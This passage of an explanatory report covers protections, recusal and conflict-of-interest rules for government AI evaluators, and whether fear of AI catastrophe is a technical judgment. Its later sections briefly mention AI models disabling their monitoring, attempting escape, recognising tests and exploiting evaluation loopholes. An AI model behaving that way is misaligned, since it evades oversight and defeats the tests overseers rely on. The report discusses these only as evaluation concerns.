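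The main dispute is over a phrase in the 1978 act, which lets the president exempt posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". The challengers argue that Congress meant political appointees. The administration reads the phrase as covering career officials who influence policy. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Civil Service Jolt Crafted With Eye on Legal Challenges* explains that 8,000 senior posts are easier to fit within it than 50,000. The challengers also argue that employees who had already earned job protection cannot lose it without notice and a hearing. Bednar takes this argument seriously but expects the Supreme Court to be hostile to it. A claim that the president skipped public consultation looks weaker because, as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* notes, the law on rulemaking does not treat him as an agency.

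The administration has also dismissed some officials on the theory that Article II of the Constitution lets the president remove them whatever the statute requires. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reported on 27 October that Judge Jesse Furman had rejected this theory, warning that it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system". His decision does not settle whether Schedule Policy/Career, which relies on an exception in the statute, will stand. But the case could matter even more, because if higher courts accepted the Article II theory, established evaluators could become as easy to dismiss as officials in the new category.

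### Can fear of AI be a protected belief in Britain?

British law gives officials less freedom to criticise policy, but it protects some beliefs directly. The Equality Act 2010 forbids employers, including government departments, from discriminating over religion or philosophical belief, and it protects employees from their first day.

The leading case on what counts as a philosophical belief concerned climate change. Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, claimed that the company had made him redundant because he believed that humanity was heading for catastrophic climate change and had a moral duty to prevent it. He had given up flying and renovated his home to cut its emissions. In *Grainger v Nicholson* (2009), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that such a belief could qualify as a philosophical belief under earlier regulations. The judge set out five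 criteria for deciding whether a belief qualifies, which tribunals still use. The appeal did not decide why Nicholson had lost his job, and the parties later settled.

| Criterion | Belief that AI could cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The person genuinely holds it | Easy to show for someone who chose her career because of it |
| It is a belief, not an opinion based on the present state of information | Doubtful if it is only a probability estimate |
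| It concerns a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour | Yes |
| It has a certain level of cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance | Probably, since tribunals do not ask whether a belief is true |
| It is worthy of respect in a democratic society and compatible with human dignity and the rights of others | Yes, unless it includes support for violence against AI companies |

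The second criterion comes from the case of Andrew McClintock, a magistrate who did not want to place children with same-sex couples. He lost in 2007 because he objected that the evidence on such placements was inadequate, and the tribunal treated that as an opinion. The British evaluator's 10% estimate could fail for the same reason. If one good experiment would lead her to lower it to 3%, it looks like an opinion based on present information.

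Nicholson's view also drew on scientific evidence, but he combined that evidence with a moral duty that shaped how he lived. An evaluator who believes that people must act to prevent human extinction, and who chose her job and gives away part of her income for that reason, is in much the same position. No tribunal seems to have ruled on belief in AI risk, but she has a good argument under *Grainger*.

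This creates an awkward incentive, because her legal protection is strongest if her concern resembles a creed and weakest if it is a provisional judgment that she would revise after the next round of tests. A testing body should want the provisional judgment. In a tribunal, however, she might have to stress how deeply she holds a conviction after always playing down its influence on her work.

The judge in *Grainger* recognised that support for a political party may not count as a philosophical belief. Since 2013, however, an employee dismissed for her political opinions or affiliation has been able to claim unfair dismissal without completing the usual qualifying period. This helps recruits on short contracts, although they still have to show that the dismissal was unfair.

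### Holding a belief and voicing it

In *Higgs v Farmor's School* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that an employer discriminates unlawfully if it dismisses someone merely for expressing a protected belief that it or others dislike. An employer may act against an objectionable way of expressing the belief, but only if its response is proportionate. The school, in Gloucestershire, had dismissed Kristie Higgs, a pastoral administrator, after a parent complained about Facebook posts she had shared that attacked teaching about same-sex marriage and gender identity.

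The school lost because dismissal was out of proportion to anything Higgs had done. She had written little of the offending language herself, the posts did not mention the school, and nobody claimed that she had treated any pupil badly.

If the evaluator's belief qualifies, UK AISI could not refuse her a promotion because a manager thinks that people who worry about extinction are cranks. Nor could it easily punish her for telling a friend at dinner about her 10% estimate. If she published an article demanding that ministers halt the development of powerful models, however, the department could argue that it objected to a civil servant campaigning on her own ministers' policy, and that it would have objected just as much to an article calling for faster development. That defence would be hard to sustain if the department had let a colleague publish an article calling for faster development.

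The department could also cite *Ahmed v United Kingdom* (1998), in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld limits on the political activities of senior council officers. Under *Higgs*, a warning over one polite article would still be much easier to justify than dismissal.

### Two officials who attacked policy in public

Courts in Canada and Australia have upheld the dismissal of officials who criticised government policy, but the Canadian court gave officials more freedom to warn about danger.

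Neil Fraser, a Canadian tax official, campaigned in the early 1980s against the government's switch to metric measurement and its proposed charter of rights. Neither policy was part of his work. He compared the government to oppressive regimes, ignored warnings and was dismissed. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the dismissal in 1985. It held that the public must be able to see its officials as impartial, and that his sustained and bitter attacks undermined this.

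The court added that an official may oppose policy publicly in some circumstances, for instance if the policy "jeopardized the life, health or safety of the public servant or others". This exception seems to fit an evaluator who fears a catastrophe, and it has helped scientists before. In 2000 a federal court set aside the reprimands of two Health Canada drug evaluators who had raised safety concerns on television. But their concerns were about drugs that their own department was reviewing. A 10% chance of disaster from future AI systems is more remote, and a judge might doubt that a particular policy caused the risk to life.

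Australia's High Court took a stricter line in *Comcare v Banerji* (2019). Michaela Banerji, an immigration department employee, posted thousands of tweets under a pseudonym, nearly all of them off duty and on her own phone. Many attacked the department, its policies and ministers. The department identified and dismissed her. The High Court unanimously upheld the public service rules behind the dismissal, reasoning that anonymous posts can still damage trust in an apolitical service because their writers can be identified.

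Australia's constitutional freedom of political communication limits the laws that Parliament may pass and gives no one a personal right to speak. The court therefore asked whether the rules were justified in general, and did not weigh Banerji's interest in speaking against the harm her tweets had caused, as an American court would have under *Pickering*. An Australian evaluator with a pseudonymous account about AI risk could still argue that dismissal was too harsh a penalty for her posts, but she could not claim a constitutional right to have written them.

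## When must an official with ties to AI companies or safety funders step aside?

Conflict-of-interest rules are mostly about money and relationships, so laws that protect an official's opinions give her little protection if she owns shares in a company whose models she tests. The rules can take her off a matter even when nobody doubts her honesty. The usual remedy is recusal, which means stepping aside from a matter because of an interest, a tie or a prejudgment.

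### The criminal rule on financial interests

The strictest American rule is a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009). It bars an executive branch employee from taking part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" in which she knows she has a financial interest.

Advising, recommending and investigating can all count as taking part. An evaluator who runs the tests and writes the report but leaves every decision to others is therefore probably covered, as are part-time advisers whom the government employs.

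A particular matter focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small, identifiable class of them. Testing one developer's model very likely qualifies, as would a standard written for the handful of companies that train the most advanced models. The statute also covers matters without named parties, according to the Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which interprets it and called the narrower reading a misunderstanding in the Federal Register (1996). A plan to spread AI through the whole economy would normally be too broad to count.

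The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the interest. According to OGE's guide to *18 U.S.C. § 208*, a gain or loss must be a real possibility but need not be probable. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the size of the gain or loss does not matter, but an effect that comes only through the general economy does not count.

The statute treats some other interests as the employee's own, including those of her spouse and minor children, any organisation she serves as a director or employee, and anyone with whom she is negotiating a job. This matters for Paul Christiano, whose critics in 2024 worried about his beliefs. If he is still at the US testing centre when he joins the OpenAI Foundation's board, the foundation's large stake in OpenAI will count as his, and he will need a waiver to test the company's models. His agreement to join may already have the same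 effect.

Courts have read the statute broadly. Courtney Stadd, a NASA official, steered earmarked research money to a university that was a client of his consulting business. According to Justia's *USA v. Courtney Stadd* (2011), an appeals court upheld his conviction and agreed that dividing up the money counted as a "particular matter" under the statute. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison, but prosecutions are rare. In August 2026 TRAC Reports, which compiles federal court data, showed two under this section for the financial year.

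### Small holdings, private shares and the Anthropic listing

OGE exempts small holdings of publicly traded securities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions Pursuant to 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)*, an employee may work on a matter to which a company is a party if she, her spouse and her minor children together own no more than $15,000 of securities in all the companies the matter affects. The limit is $25,000 if those companies are affected but are not parties. For general rules, the limits are $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies.

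Private shares do not qualify for the exemption at any value, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2001) defines a publicly traded security as one registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The reason is presumably that an ethics officer cannot check the price of a share that has no market. Oddly, this means an evaluator with $14,000 of Microsoft shares can test Microsoft's models, while one with $50 of OpenAI shares may have to step aside from testing OpenAI's.

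Anthropic crossed this line on 19 November 2026, when it listed on Nasdaq. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives the offer price as $83. An evaluator who bought 170 shares at that price would have held $14,110 of stock, which is under the limit. When trading opened at $111.50, her shares would have been worth $18,955, and once she knew this, she could not have worked on Anthropic's models until she sold 36 of them.

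OpenAI was still private at the start of December 2026. It filed for a listing in June and planned to complete it by the end of the year, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), but has postponed it to the first half of 2027.

### Former employers, friends and causes

A recruit who has sold all her shares may still look partial to her old company. The appearance rule, 5 C.F.R. 2635.502, covers this, but only in a "particular matter involving specific parties". That includes a test of one company's model but not a general standard.

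Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), an employee should stay out of such a matter if someone she has a "covered relationship" with is a party or represents one, and a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. Covered relationships include those with close relatives, business partners, a spouse's employer and anyone she worked for in the past year, counted from her resignation. Collin Burns, who came to the centre from Anthropic, would have faced this restriction had he stayed.

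Her agency can authorise her to take part anyway if the government's need for her outweighs the doubts about her impartiality. It may consider how sensitive the matter is, how much discretion she has and how hard it would be to find someone else. The regulation gives the example of a new Securities and Exchange Commission employee whose old firm is under investigation for insider trading. The agency might keep that employee off the investigation but let them review one of the firm's routine filings. A testing centre with few specialists could often argue that it has nobody else, so the exception could be large.

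Friendship is not a covered relationship, but it can still be a reason to step aside. For example, a Defense Department official testing a jet engine could reasonably conclude that he should withdraw if his lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it. The people who can evaluate advanced AI often studied, worked or lived with the people who build it, so many evaluators will have a friend like this.

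Membership of a cause matters only if the employee is an active participant in an organisation, for instance by serving as an officer or spending significant time promoting its programmes. Paying dues or donating does not count. This rule does not stop an evaluator who gives a tenth of her salary to an AI safety charity from working on a contract the charity is bidding for. If she chairs its annual fundraising drive, she should step aside.

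A note to the rule states that it gives employees no reason to stay out of a matter because of their "political, religious, or moral views", so her 10% estimate is not a conflict of interest. But a note to a neighbouring section of the Code of Federal Regulations lets supervisors reassign work because of concerns about appearances that the rules do not cover. A manager who distrusts her views can therefore give her tests to someone else, subject to the laws against political discrimination.

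### Exit payments and outside pay

AI companies pay far more than governments, so a company or charity might want to make up some of the lost pay for someone who moves into government. Another criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 209, forbids outsiders to pay an executive branch employee for her government work, and forbids her to accept such pay. If a safety funder paid a NIST evaluator $100,000 a year to supplement her salary, both would risk prosecution. She may keep a normal pension from her former employer. The ban does not cover unpaid workers or special government employees, who usually serve up to 130 days a year.

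The statute also doesn't cover payments made before the government job begins. In the 1980s Boeing paid five executives a total of $485,000 when they left for government posts. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the payments were lawful because the men were not yet government employees when they received the money.

A separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary payments from former employers*, partly closes this gap. It applies if an employer decides, after learning that a departing employee may join the government, to pay her more than $10,000 outside its established pay and benefit schemes. For two years after the payment, she may not work on any particular matter to which that employer is a party, unless her agency waives the restriction.

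### A recruit with three ties

Suppose a researcher resigns from OpenAI on 1 September 2026 and joins the US testing centre a month later. She keeps OpenAI shares worth $400,000. In 2025 she finished a research project funded by a $60,000 grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of the safety community. Her first assignment is to test OpenAI's newest model.

| Tie | What she may not work on | For how long | Rule |
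|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 of private shares | Tests of OpenAI's models, standards for the few leading developers, and any test of a rival's model that would directly affect OpenAI's value | Until she sells the shares or gets a waiver | 18 U.S.C. 208 |
| Former job at OpenAI | Matters to which OpenAI is a party, such as tests of its models | Until 1 September 2027, unless the agency authorises her | 5 C.F.R. 2635.502 |
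| Finished grant | Normally nothing | Not applicable | 5 C.F.R. 2635.502 would apply if the grant were still running and the funder were a party |

The shares are by far the biggest problem, because they could keep her from most of the centre's work for as long as she owns them. Her agency could waive the conflict only if it found in writing that her interest was too small to be likely to affect her integrity in the job. That would be hard to justify if the $400,000 is most of her savings.

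The obvious way to remove a financial conflict is to sell the asset. Federal law contains no general duty to divest, though agency ethics staff may require it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*. An employee who has to sell can ask OGE for a certificate that lets her postpone capital gains tax if she reinvests in government bonds or diversified funds. At a tax rate of 20%, she could postpone up to $80,000 in tax on a $400,000 gain. But private shares are harder to sell, because the holder usually needs the company's permission or a sale that the company organises.

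If her shares were in Anthropic, there would at least be a market for them. She would still have to sell $385,000 worth to come under the limit, and most existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days. Anthropic let its staff sell up to 10% of their holdings immediately, but even if that allowance covered a former employee, she would be unable to sell the remaining $360,000 or so until roughly mid-May 2027.

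Once she had sold, she could write standards for the whole industry and test other companies' models straight away. She would have to wait until September to test OpenAI's, or until August 2028 if OpenAI had also given her a special $50,000 farewell payment in August 2026.

Her grant creates almost no legal difficulty, because Coefficient Giving is unlikely to be a party to a model test. The appearance rule may be too lenient here. If the centre were choosing a nonprofit to build tests, most of the bidders might depend on the funder that had recently paid her, and the rule would not automatically apply to any of them. She could still ask an ethics officer for advice, which the rule allows for ties it does not list.

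### David Sacks's waivers

The best-known waivers in AI policy went to a political adviser, David Sacks. A venture capitalist, he became President Trump's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee, and kept his role at his firm, Craft Ventures. In March 2025 the White House waived section 208 for his remaining cryptocurrency interests. According to the waiver, he and the firm had sold more than $200 million of digital assets, of which at least $85 million was his. A second waiver that summer covered AI.

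The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, and that his policies could benefit some of them. He called the article a "nothing burger". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules and that government service had cost him money.

The number of companies an official has invested in is a poor measure of temptation, since hundreds of tiny stakes may be worth less than one large one. Sacks had also sold a great deal of his investments. But someone who advises the president on chips, exports and regulation can affect nearly every AI company at once, so Sacks could hardly recuse himself and keep the job.

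The waiver test also tends to favour the rich, because OGE's regulations let an agency weigh a holding's value against the employee's other assets. An agency may therefore judge a million dollars insubstantial for an investor with hundreds of millions, but $400,000 substantial for an evaluator. This has some logic, since the same sum would probably tempt the investor less. The decision rests with the official responsible for the appointment, or that official's delegate. For senior White House staff this is the White House counsel, who also works for the president. The public can at least request a copy of such a waiver, which makes it easier to challenge than an informal arrangement.

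### Fellows with outside funding

Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon described a different kind of tie in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid fellows to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

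Critics feared that Horizon fellows would shift Congress's attention from present harms to speculative catastrophes, and that the regulation they favoured would entrench the leading companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not exist to promote particular policies. Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was a separate organisation.

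The report did not show that any fellow had broken a rule or shaped a bill to suit a funder. Sections 208 and 209 do not apply to congressional staff, who are covered by House and Senate ethics rules. In the executive branch, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and eligible nonprofits lend staff to agencies while continuing to pay them. Section 208 still applies to people on loan, and the lender's financial interests count as theirs because they remain its employees. For example, a fellow on loan could not help an agency decide whether to give her institute a grant.

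The statutes barely cover career ties. A fellow whose next job depends on the goodwill of safety funders has a reason to please them, even if none of them has money at stake in a decision. The same applies to fellows funded by industry. In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, were helping to pay for AI fellows in Congress through a scientific association. Those companies had a much more direct financial interest in the bills than safety funders did. Offices could reasonably require both kinds of fellow to disclose who pays them.

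### When does a strong view disqualify?

American courts have occasionally made officials step aside for prejudging a matter. The standard depends on whether the official is judging a case or making a general rule.

In *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools v. FTC* (1970), an appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order in a deceptive-advertising case against a chain of schools. While the case was pending before the commission, its chairman had given a speech criticising that kind of advertising. The court found that a disinterested observer might conclude that he had "in some measure adjudged the facts as well as the law" before hearing the case.

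A later chairman, Michael Pertschuk, had campaigned for limits on television advertising to children before the commission began writing a rule on it. Advertisers tried to disqualify him. In *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), the same appeals court refused. It held that an official must leave a rulemaking only if there is clear and convincing proof of an "unalterably closed mind" on critical matters, because agencies need officials who have views about policy. Pertschuk later withdrew voluntarily.

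Under these tests, an official who had said for years that AI could kill everyone could help write a general safety standard, provided she would still listen to contrary evidence. If she were deciding whether a particular company had broken that standard, she would have to avoid saying beforehand that it was guilty. Even a strong view about a company may not disqualify an official who brings a case but does not decide it. In 2022 a judge rejected Facebook's argument that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, should have stayed out of the commission's decision to sue because she had already written that Facebook was a monopolist.

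A model evaluator usually does neither job. She reports what a model did, so the prejudgment cases hardly apply to her. A company that thinks she decided in advance would do better to ask the centre to rerun the test.

British courts ask whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias, the test set by the House of Lords in *Porter v Magill* (2001). They also strike down decisions by officials who made up their minds before considering the arguments (predetermination), but officials are allowed to lean one way. In 2008 the Court of Appeal upheld Redcar councillors' approval of a seafront development, even though the ruling group had already backed the scheme.

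Belonging to a cause can matter more than holding an opinion about it. In December 1998 the Lords set aside their own ruling on the extradition of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, because one of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, was a director of a charity linked to Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. Nobody had to show that he was actually biased. This strict rule applies to judges, but an official who is a trustee of an AI safety charity should take it as a warning if she has to rule on a dispute involving the charity.

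The courts are more lenient about officials' friendships. In 2021 the High Court found apparent bias in a pandemic research contract awarded without competition to a firm run by friends of Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling the next year.

### British declarations of interest

Britain has no close equivalent of section 208. The Civil Service Management Code requires officials to declare business interests and shareholdings that they could further through their position, including those of close family as far as they know. They must follow the department's instructions about keeping, selling or managing them. There is no $15,000 threshold and no fixed year away from a former employer. If the recruit with three ties joined UK AISI, her managers could tell her to sell the shares, keep her off OpenAI's models or accept the risk.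 A breach would normally be a disciplinary matter rather than a criminal one.

This flexibility helped the government to appoint Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in June 2023 as chair of the taskforce that became UK AISI. He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups and held a stake in Anthropic. In April 2023 he had argued in the Financial Times that governments should slow the race towards "God-like AI". The government said he had agreed to measures to manage his conflicts of interest, which reportedly included selling personal holdings in companies that built the most powerful models. These measures covered his investments but not his opinions, much as the American rules would have done.

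UK AISI does not seem to have published its own policy on staff shareholdings, so outsiders cannot tell whether its evaluators may test models from companies in which they own shares. Many of its recruits come from AI companies, so publishing even a short summary of its policy would make its reports easier to trust.

### Leaving for an AI company

An evaluator who is looking for her next job may want to please a company she is testing. In the United States, section 208 applies as soon as she negotiates with a prospective employer. The ethics rules make her step aside earlier, when she starts seeking the job, so she should not evaluate OpenAI's model after sending the company her CV.

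After she leaves, 18 U.S.C. 207 restricts what she may do for her new employer, though it does not stop her from taking the job. She may never represent the company before the government on a specific matter in which she took a substantial part. If she held a senior post, she normally may not lobby her old agency for a year. She could still advise her new colleagues privately on how the centre runs its tests, unless a duty of confidentiality prevented it.

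Former members of Britain's senior civil service must seek permission for some outside jobs for two years after leaving, and more junior officials normally must for one year. One reason they may need permission is that they have seen commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors, as most of UK AISI's model testers would have. The department may impose a waiting period or forbid former officials to use what they learned. The rules are weak because they depend largely on former officials' willingness to comply. Critics had long called the committee that advised on the most senior cases toothless, and in October 2025 the government abolished it and moved its work on officials to the Civil Service Commission.

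## Is concern about catastrophic AI risk a political commitment or a technical judgment?

Conflict-of-interest rules don't settle whether an official's belief that AI could kill everyone is political. The answer affects how an evaluator may fairly use her belief, because governments want her technical judgment but not her politics. People who worry about an AI catastrophe usually hold several beliefs at once, some technical and some not.

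### Four claims inside one worry

The evaluator who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% probably makes all of these claims.

| Claim | Example | Kind | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What models can do | "This model can break into hospital software without help." | Empirical | Running the test again |
| How likely a catastrophe is | "The chance this century is 10%." | Empirical, but nobody can measure it yet | Better evidence, slowly and in part |
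| How much the harm weighs | "Halving that chance would be worth slower growth and later medicines." | Value judgment | No experiment |
| What government should do | "Ministers should make companies delay dangerous models." | Policy | A political decision, informed by evidence |

Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. An economist might agree about the 10% and still oppose a delay because she expects less careful developers abroad to catch up. A senator might want compulsory tests because he fears hackers, without ever having thought about extinction.

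A claim about what an AI model can do is technical in the ordinary sense. When the US testing centre and UK AISI assessed the safeguards on Kimi K3, other evaluators could run the model and check the result. A claim about how likely a catastrophe is also concerns facts, since a catastrophe either will happen or won't. But there are no past AI catastrophes to count, so nobody can check an evaluator's estimate of a 10% chance in the same way.

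No test can show how much a catastrophe matters compared with faster growth, or whether people who don't yet exist should count. In a democracy, voters and the people they elect make these choices. The policy claim depends on the other three claims and on a prediction that the law would work. A statement that the tests show we do or don't need a licensing law is therefore never purely technical.

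### How much evidence is enough?

The evaluator can't leave all value judgments to ministers, because she has to decide how much evidence justifies a warning. Philosophers call this the problem of inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the classic argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

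Suppose the evaluator must decide whether to flag a model as dangerous, and she thinks it will cause serious harm with probability p. Flagging a harmless model causes a loss of C, and staying silent about a harmful one causes society a loss of L. The expected loss is (1 − p) × C from flagging and p × L from silence. Flagging is therefore the better choice when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is larger than C/(C + L).

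In this example, a false alarm costs $10 million, mostly through a delayed release, and each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators have used.

| The harm she has in mind | L | She should flag if the chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A fault as costly as the false alarm | $10 million | 50% |
| A serious cyberattack | $90 million | 10% |
| Damage on the scale of a major disaster | $1 billion | About 1% |
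| A pandemic that kills a million people | $10 trillion | 1 in a million |
| The death of all eight billion people | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 8 billion |
| The same, plus 100 future lives lost for each person alive today | About $8 quintillion | About 1 in 800 billion |

Two evaluators might agree that a model has a 2% chance of causing harm but respond differently. One is thinking of the $90 million cyberattack and stays silent, while the other is thinking of the $1 billion disaster and flags the model. They may disagree about a fact, such as how far an attack would spread. The facts are the same in the last two rows, however, which differ only because a longtermist counts the future lives and someone else does not.

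Values also affect C, the cost of a false alarm. An official who believes that every delay to AI postpones cures for disease will set C much higher. If she sets it at $1 billion, she will flag a $1 billion harm only when its chance exceeds 50%. A relaxed attitude to AI therefore depends on value judgments, just as a worried one does.

The formula leads to absurd advice at the bottom of the table. No test could show that a model's chance of causing extinction is below 1 in 8 billion, so the evaluator would flag every model, whatever the test results. Ministers would learn nothing from her flags and would soon ignore them. The formula also assumes, optimistically, that a flag prevents the harm.

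An evaluator can rely less on her own values by using a definition of catastrophic harm that legislators have already set. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to mitigate risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who works from a definition like that is applying a public value judgment, even if she privately cares far more about the distant future.

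Most AI companies' value judgments are less visible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that companies usually set thresholds by what a model can do, as a stand-in for how likely and severe the harm would be. Whoever picks the capability level is still choosing how much risk to accept. Even the sensible-sounding advice in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), to err on the side of safety when data are scarce, assumes that a missed harm is worse than a false alarm.

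### Can scientists just report the probability?

Rudner anticipated the objection that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses because they can report a probability, such as 2%, and let ministers decide whether it is too high. He replied that reporting 2% means accepting the hypothesis that the figure is 2%, which needs evidence of its own.

His reply has little force when the number is a plain count. An evaluator who writes that a model tried to disable its monitoring in three runs out of a hundred makes hardly any value judgment. The reply has more force when the number is a guess about the coming century, because she must decide how much evidence she needs before giving a minister a figure of 10%. Testing bodies also often have to answer yes or no. Steele, in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, accepted that critics had found real faults in Rudner's argument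 but revived his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

The philosopher of science Heather Douglas tried to define which uses of values in science are legitimate. According to Fagan's review of her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas distinguished two roles for values. In the direct role, a value is itself a reason for a decision, which is legitimate when a scientist chooses what to study. In the indirect role, a value helps her decide how much uncertainty to tolerate, which is legitimate when she judges a hypothesis. Science becomes politicised when a value replaces evidence in that judgment.

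An evaluator may decide before a test that two escape attempts in a hundred will trigger a warning, because a missed danger could kill people. She may not use that reason to justify reporting two attempts as five.

Critics object even to the indirect role for values. In *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) argue that science's own standards are enough to set thresholds for evidence, and that social values would invite wishful thinking and make disagreements harder to resolve. Their worry is reasonable for a journal article, since researchers can wait for more data, but a government evaluator can't wait if her minister must decide on Friday. She can at least publish her threshold and the raw results, so that people with other values can apply a different threshold.

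### The technical reading

The best evidence for treating AI risk as a technical subject is that experts with very different views have described it together. More than 100 experts guided *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and governments as different as those of China, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom nominated members of its advisory panel. The agreement has limits, since the United States does not appear in the report's list of countries. Civil servants at UK AISI served in the secretariat, and the report makes no policy recommendations.

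Its contributors include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of extinction, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, prominent sceptics of such warnings. The report does not claim to represent each contributor's views, so it does not prove that the sceptics have changed their minds. It does show that people who disagree about the danger can write about the same evidence.

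Some of that evidence bears directly on catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues found that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. They also reported that several companies added extra safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In Rudner's terms, the companies thought a missed danger would be so bad that they should act without proof.

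Concern also extends well beyond the safety community. Katja Grace's 2023 survey went to people who had published at leading AI conferences, and the median respondent put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Her organisation has ties to the safety community and only about 15% of those invited responded, but most respondents were ordinary AI researchers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) includes the assessment of loss-of-control risk among its research priorities, which suggests that scientists take the problem seriously but do not yet know how to measure the risk.

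### The sceptics' best argument

A sceptic can accept every test result and still deny that the 10% is a technical estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that forecasters normally justify a probability by counting similar past events or by using a well-tested model of how the event comes about, and that they can do neither for extinction by AI. On this view the 10% is a personal hunch, and expressing it as a number gives it more authority with ministers than it deserves.

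The surveys offer some support for this. Grace's respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but even odds that every job would be fully automated only by 2116. The two questions are close to equivalent, yet the answers are about 70 years apart. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. Months of argument, with prizes for persuasion, barely changed either group's estimates. The disagreement has lasted, and according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 report cautioned that experts differ widely on how likely a loss of control is.

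Sceptics can also explain why so many people in the field give high probabilities of catastrophe. People who find a few books and essays convincing choose careers in AI safety, often with money from funders who found the same essays convincing. If a hundred evaluators took their 10% estimate from the same sources, a minister would be wrong to treat them as a hundred independent opinions. On this view, the estimate is closer to a shared creed than to a judgment each of them worked out.

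If concern about catastrophic AI risk is a political commitment, it should be hard to shift with evidence, and this can be tested. Suppose an evaluator puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. A model then completes a thousand test runs without misbehaving, which she thinks is twice as likely if AI is safe as if it is dangerous. Her odds of catastrophe should fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 18, or about 5%. If she says the result would not change her mind at all, the sceptic who calls her concern a political commitment has a point.

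An official may have a good reason to change her estimate of a model's danger only slightly after a clean safety test. If the model can tell that it is being tested, a dangerous system is nearly as likely to behave well as a safe one. If a clean result is only 1.1 times as likely from a safe system, her estimate that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 9%. To others, this looks a lot like dogmatism. She can defend herself by naming a result that would change her estimate a lot, such as clean runs in a test that the model demonstrably could not recognise.

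The sceptics' argument weakens confident estimates more than the case for concern. The lack of past cases undermines an estimate of 0.01% as much as one of 10%, and officials who decline to use any number usually end up acting as if the risk were zero. The superforecasters' 0.38% would still amount to about 30 million expected deaths, though finding that persuasive requires a value judgment about small chances of huge losses. Ties to a movement explain why some people hold the view, but not why Hinton and Bengio do. The 10% is best seen as a judgment about facts that the evidence constrains only loosely, so it would be wrong to call it either a political opinion or a finding.

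### Has AI risk become a party issue?

A technical judgment can become a partisan marker if one party adopts it. By the end of 2026, this had begun to happen in the United States with views on AI regulation, but much less with concern about catastrophic risk.

Polls showed that people in both parties were worried about AI. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that in late 2025 the Pew Research Center found nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats more concerned than excited about AI. Gallup had found that 80% of adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. The parties differed when pollsters asked about AI in general. In an NBC News poll from March 2026, Republicans split evenly, with 33% positive and 33% negative, while Democrats were 20% positive and 56% negative. But Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reports that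 20% of voters trusted Republicans more on the issue and 19% trusted Democrats more. These surveys mostly measured feelings about jobs and daily life, so they are poor evidence of views on extinction risk.

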